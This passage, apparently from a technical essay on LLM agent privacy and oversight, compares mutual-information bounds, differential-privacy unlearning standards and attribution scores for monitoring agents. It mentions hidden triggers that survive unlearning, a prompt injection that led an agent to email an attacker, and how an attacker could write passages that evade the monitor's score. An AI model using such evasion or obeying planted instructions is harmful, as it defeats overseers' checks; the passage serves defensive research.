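A limit on mutual information also needs to cover the whole run. If each step can reveal 0.05 bits beyond what was already observed, 200 steps can reveal 10 bits, enough to identify an employer's maximum price among 1,000 possibilities. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found small leaks of this sort, in which a model's harmless answers carry some information about a secret that it correctly refuses to reveal. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*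 (Asif and Amiri, 2026) studies chains of agents that each hold a separate secret. In its upper bound, an agent's leak doubles with each agent that comes after it. But if the secrets are independent of each other and of all the other inputs, adding the agents' leaks without doubling gives a valid limit. Mutual information is also an average, so influence that occurs only on a rare trigger barely raises it.

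Differential privacy was designed to allow a small difference, and it handles all three tests predictably. Its bound applies to every dataset and every output. The total bound grows with each release, but the auditor can calculate it in advance.

The relaxed retrain standard requires an unlearning method to produce weights whose distribution is within (ε, δ) of the distribution from retraining. If the agent has no other access to the deleted data, everything it later does with those weights is further processing of them, so the same bound holds for all its answers together and doesn't grow with their number. The bound also covers hidden triggers, because a model with a given trigger must be about as likely to result from unlearning as from retraining.

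Comparing average predictions on a test set is much weaker. A model could match its retrained counterpart on every test question and still recall the vendor's report when shown the coded order. Small differences in its predictions can also accumulate over a long task and lead it into situations the test set didn't cover. The guarantee also fails under further processing if someone has access to the model itself, as with the image classifiers whose internal features still revealed a deleted category.

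**Context removal.** "Almost removed" can mean two things with very different consequences. One is that removal occasionally fails but is otherwise complete. If a program fully restores the earlier context in at least 99% of runs on any order, the distance from a world without the report is at most 0.01 for all of the agent's later work, however many steps it takes, because the successful runs contain nothing that could cause a difference.

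Suppose every run keeps a short note that changes the next answer very little. The note could still change later answers a lot. For example, "supply looks tight" may have no effect while the agent books a meeting, but a large effect when it bids for aluminium the next day. This is possible because contexts with very different contents can produce similar answers, and each later step processes the context again.

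### Using a weak bound to decide what to check

Defenders of a score like Geometric Information Flow can reply that it can be useful without proving non-influence. A monitor may only need to choose which passages and actions to examine more closely, and for that the ranking matters more than the bound.

The evidence for this use is fairly good. Štorek and colleagues gave a language model only the one to three highest-scoring passages behind each action and asked it whether to allow the action. Depending on the model and the measure, it did 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as when it read the whole run. With one passage, it used about a third as many tokens on AgentDojo and MSB. A model other than the agent's own can also calculate the scores. When a model with 0.6 billion parameters did so for runs by a model 200 times larger, a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms changed by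 at most 0.7 percentage points.

The score also revealed an attack that a benchmark had counted as a failure. An agent sent an email with the wrong contents to the attacker's address, and the score attributed 31% of the influence on the address to the planted instruction.

Misses still matter in triage. A passage whose effect is saturated may get a low score despite influencing the output, and an attacker who knows how the score works could try to write such a passage. A high score for the market report would be a good reason to rerun the agent without it. A low score could justify checking other cases first, but it would not prove to the vendor that the report had no effect on the bid.
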